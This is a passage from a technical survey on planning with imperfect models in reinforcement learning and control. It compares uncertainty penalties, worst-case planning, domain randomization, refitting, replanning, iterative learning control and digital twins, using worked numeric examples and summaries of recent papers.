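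A penalty large enough for a worst-case guarantee can rule out every new policy. Janner and colleagues began with a rule to accept a new policy only if its predicted gain exceeds a penalty for model error and policy change. At γ = 0.99, with model error and policy change both at 0.01, the penalty is about 600, six times the largest possible value.

Experiments on fixed recordings have had mixed results. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, restricting the planner to familiar actions helped on Wall but slightly reduced success on Cube. Kim and colleagues' test screened out many bad decisions but approved very few decisions of any kind when the data were poor.

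The layer normalization results in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* also suggest that some of the usual conservatism may be needed because the networks are unstable rather than because the data are fixed.

### When the set of models misses the truth

The size of an uncertainty set is usually based on the amount of data, so the set accounts only for sampling error. For example, fitting the one-risk pump model to 10,000 fast days, a tenth of them hot, gives a risk of 0.036, with a 95% interval from about 0.032 to 0.040. Even the highest risk in this interval is below the break-even point, so the worst-case plan is to run the pump fast every day, with predicted earnings of at least 2.2. But if half of all days are hot, the pump earns only 1.0 under this plan.

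The average risk under the new conditions is 0.10, more than 30 standard errors from the estimate. A longer log would narrow the interval further and make the guarantee look safer. The operator needs outside knowledge, such as a manufacturer's warning about hot weather, to include 0.10 in the set.

The controller whose model leaves out a one-step delay has the same problem. When its inputs change every ten steps, its estimate of the input's effect settles near 0.9. If the goal is to cancel each deviation, a worst-case design that allows any effect from 0.85 to 0.95 still gives a gain of about 1.22, which makes the real system unstable. To prevent this, the uncertainty set would have to include models with a delay.

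### Randomized simulators

Domain randomization designs one policy to do well on average over many versions of a simulator. Robotics groups vary physical parameters in this way, and sometimes the appearance of the scene. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse a version that takes the range of variation from the data:

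1. Estimate the system's parameters and calculate a confidence region around the estimate.
2. Draw many sets of parameters at random from that region.
3. Start with the certainty-equivalent controller and adjust it to reduce the total cost over the systems that it currently stabilizes.
4. Repeat the adjustment until the controller stops improving.

In one example, a single state x follows next x = ax + u + noise, where u is the control input, with a cost of x² + 1000u² per step. The true a is 1.05, but the estimate is 1.01. Certainty equivalence, which treats the estimate as exact, gives a feedback gain of 0.042. That gain is too small to stabilize the real system, so the deviation from zero grows by about 0.8% a step.

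Suppose the data are consistent with any value of a from 0.96 to 1.06. The table compares three controllers. The worst-case controller minimizes the highest cost over this range, and the randomized one minimizes the average cost.

| Controller | Gain | Extra cost if a is 1.05 | Extra cost if a is 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent, using 1.01 | 0.042 | unstable | 0 |
| Randomized | 0.082 | 9% | 27% |
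| Worst-case | 0.124 | 2% | 73% |

The randomized controller has to stabilize almost all systems in the range, because even a small share of unstable ones would make the average cost infinite. Apart from this requirement, it gives extreme cases less influence than the worst-case controller does.

Fujinami and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the extra cost from domain randomization falls at the best possible rate, as it does with certainty equivalence. The randomization range has to shrink as the data grow, because a fixed range would leave some extra cost that more data couldn't remove. They also improved the known rate for worst-case control from 1/√N to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, but with a less favourable constant than for the other two methods. The bounds depend on how sensitive the cost is to the parameters, divided by how much information the data give about them.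 The bounds for domain randomization and certainty equivalence add up this ratio over the directions in which the parameters can vary, while the worst-case bound multiplies the largest ratio by the number of parameters. If only one of 18 parameters mattered, the worst-case bound would be 18 times as large as the others. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that worst-case control really does have this disadvantage, but haven't proved it.

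In 500 trials on a slightly unstable system with three state variables, worst-case control and domain randomization both stabilized it with fewer runs than certainty equivalence needed. As data increased, domain randomization overtook worst-case control and matched certainty equivalence. On a simulated pendulum, domain randomization also did better than certainty equivalence when data was scarce. The theory explains the early advantage of worst-case control, but its guarantee for domain randomization requires even more data than its guarantee for certainty equivalence.

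These results assume that the real system belongs to the model class. Fujinami and colleagues say that robustness to misspecification is a key reason for domain randomization's success in robotics, but leave that question to future work. In the pump example, the plan depends on the width of the randomized range. Randomizing the risk between 0.032 and 0.040 still leads to running fast every day. A range from 0.02 to 0.18 has an average of 0.10 and leads to running slow, which earns 2.0 instead of 1.0. Neither range can produce the best plan, which depends on the temperature.

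### Refitting on the states that the plan visits

All the methods so far can work from a fixed log. If the real system is available, the planner can also collect data where its new policy needs them. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, describe a loop that Ross and Bagnell studied in 2012:

1. Take half of the new data from runs of the current policy and half from a chosen exploration distribution, which should cover the states and actions that a good policy would use.
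2. Add these data to the log and refit the model to all of it.
3. Find the best policy for the new model and return to the first step.

Both sources are necessary because the planner can fail in two ways. Let π̂ be its policy and π* a good policy to compare with it. Then

real shortfall = shortfall in the model + overestimate of π̂ + underestimate of π*

A good search makes the first part zero or less. The second part depends on model errors in the states that π̂ visits, so running π̂ collects the data needed to reduce it. The third part depends on model errors in the states that π* visits, which π̂ may never reach.

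In the pump example, the loop can correct the mix of conditions in the data but can't add temperature to the model. Suppose the one-risk model starts with 1,000 fast days, a tenth of them hot, and the operator adds only data from the planned policy. The plan is to run fast every day, so half of the new days are hot. After about 280 new days, the fitted risk passes 0.05 and the plan changes to running slow. Earnings rise from 1.0 to 2.0 a day, but by then the operator has earned about 280 less than by running slow from the start. Only a model that includes temperature could earn 2.3 a day.

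The guarantee for this loop therefore requires both a rich enough model class and a good exploration distribution. Vemula and colleagues give an example with only two candidate models in which maximum likelihood selects the one that leads to the worse decision, as it does with the pump's models A and B.

Each round of the loop also requires a new search for the best policy, and the number of simulated steps this takes can grow exponentially with the effective horizon. Vemula and colleagues avoid the full search by improving the policy only on states from the exploration distribution. In their simulated tests, this reduced the computation and real data needed.

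### Replanning and iterative learning control

Replanning corrects the starting state of each prediction without changing the model. If the model adds an error of 0.01 at every step and multiplies existing errors by 1.1, a new observation every five steps keeps the error in the predicted state below about 0.06. Without correction, the bound after 50 steps is 11.6. Each replan requires a new search, which has to finish before the next action is due. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, replanning once hid most of the planner's failures on Wall. Replanning can't fix a controller whose corrections are too strong or too late, because each new plan repeats the same mistake.

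Iterative learning control suits tasks that start from the same state every time, such as a robot arm repeating one movement. Vemula, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control*, analyse this version:

1. Run a sequence of inputs on the real system and record the path.
2. Use the imperfect model to calculate a change to the inputs that should improve on the recorded path.
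3. Apply all or part of that change and run the task again, until the calculated change is zero.

The model supplies only the direction and size of each change to the input, while the results come from the real system. Suppose a system follows next x = 1.1x + u, starts at x = 1 and should reach 0 in one step. If the model gives the input half its real effect, the calculated input is u = −2.2, and the system overshoots to −1.1. Applying a quarter of each calculated change halves the remaining error on every trial. The same mistake about the input's effect made the feedback controller in the earlier example unstable.

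The changes must at least point in the right direction. If the model had the wrong sign for the input's effect, every correction would increase the error. The method also can't cancel a disturbance that differs from one trial to the next.

Vemula and colleagues compared the worst-case loss of this method with that of planning entirely in the wrong model. When only the first step of the model is wrong, with errors ε_A and ε_B in its two matrices, the bounds are proportional to

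- (ε_A + ε_B)² for iterative learning control
- (ε_A + ε_A² + ε_B + ε_B²)² for planning in the model

Without constants, the second is 1.2 times the first when both errors are 0.1 and four times the first when both are 1, so the advantage appears mainly when the model is badly wrong.

The tests showed a similar pattern. On a simulated pendulum, both methods did well when the model's mass was nearly right. Planning in the model got worse when the mass was more than 0.07 too high, while iterative learning control stayed close to the best cost up to 0.15, then got worse too. On a simulated drone in wind that the model left out, strong wind made the cost of planning in the model grow rapidly, but iterative learning control prevented this rapid growth.

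A method with a better worst-case bound can still do worse in a particular case. Suppose the objective in the one-step example is to minimize u² + x², where u is the input and x is the final error. Planning in the wrong model then gives a value 4% above the minimum, while iterative learning control settles on an input that gives a value 11% above it. Iterative learning control stops when the model predicts no further improvement, and this happens at the wrong input if the model's estimate of the input's effect is wrong.

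### Digital twins that change during use

Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*, combine refitting with a correction for misspecification. They predict the total reward of a policy as

scale × twin's prediction + learned discrepancy

The discrepancy term has the same role as O'Hagan's δ but corrects the predicted reward of a whole policy. After each run, the method replays the recorded actions in the twin and adjusts the twin's parameters. It then chooses the next policy to test, starting near the twin's best policy and expanding the search if measured rewards justify it. Some runs vary the actions to make the parameters easier to estimate.

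The test used a simulated flow problem modelled on wind-farm control, with a twin whose equations could not match the simulated "real" system. The twin's reward predictions had a large bias but were still good enough to find a useful starting point. The search guided by the twin outperformed an unguided one from the first evaluations on the "real" system, and it stayed ahead when its search region could expand. When the region was too tightly limited, the unguided search eventually overtook it. A misspecified twin can therefore save early trials, provided the search can later depart from the twin's predictions when measurements contradict them.

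In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a digital twin with real laboratory robots on five tasks: picking up a centrifuge tube, loading it into a holder, removing a dish lid, attaching a pipette tip and transferring liquid. The twin combined a physics simulator with realistic images of the laboratory. They used it to train an initial policy and to teach a reward model to recognize progress from camera images. The policy then continued learning on the real robot for up to 25 minutes per task, with a person correcting it when necessary.

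| Training method | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Initial policy and rewards from the twin | 98% |
| Rewards from the twin, no simulated pre-training | 92% |
| Same learning framework, success-or-failure rewards only | 44% |

The rates cover the last ten attempts at each of the five tasks, so the first two rows represent 49 and 46 successes out of 50. That difference could easily be chance. But the pre-trained policy reached 80% success sooner on every task. It reached that level in about 3.9 minutes instead of 9.2 for picking up the tube, and 7.6 instead of 12.9 for removing the lid.

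The comparison with and without pre-training doesn't measure the twin's full value, because both versions used rewards learned partly from the twin. The much larger difference between 44% and 92% suggests that these rewards contributed more to final success than the initial policy did. Sun and colleagues also labelled a small set of real images to train the reward model, so the rewards did not rely on simulation alone.

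### Matching the method to the error

Since most simulators have several kinds of error, projects often combine methods.

| Method | Sampling error | Misspecification | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizons and simulations | Reduce the loss; the best length grows with the log | Limit the loss, but the model stays wrong | Little help if the next action is untried |
| Uncertainty penalties | Reduce risk but can reject good actions | Help only where the uncertainty measure detects the misfit | Avoid the gap if measured uncertainty is high there |
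| Worst-case planning | Strong protection with little data, often too cautious later | Helps only if the set includes the real behaviour | Avoids untried actions if their sets are wide |
| Randomized simulators | Help with little data and can match certainty equivalence later | Help only if the variation covers the real behaviour | Need a range based on outside knowledge |
| Refitting on visited states | Adds data where the plan needs them | Finds the best-in-class model for the new conditions | Closes the gap where the policy or exploration goes |
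| Replanning | Corrects the predicted state | Corrects many deviations, but not wrong gains or delays | Limits the damage without filling the gap |
| Iterative learning control | Corrects repeated errors | Works if the model's changes point the right way | Tests only the paths it tries |
| Twins recalibrated in use | Improve as real runs accumulate | A discrepancy term can correct predicted rewards near tested policies | Exploratory runs can close the gap |
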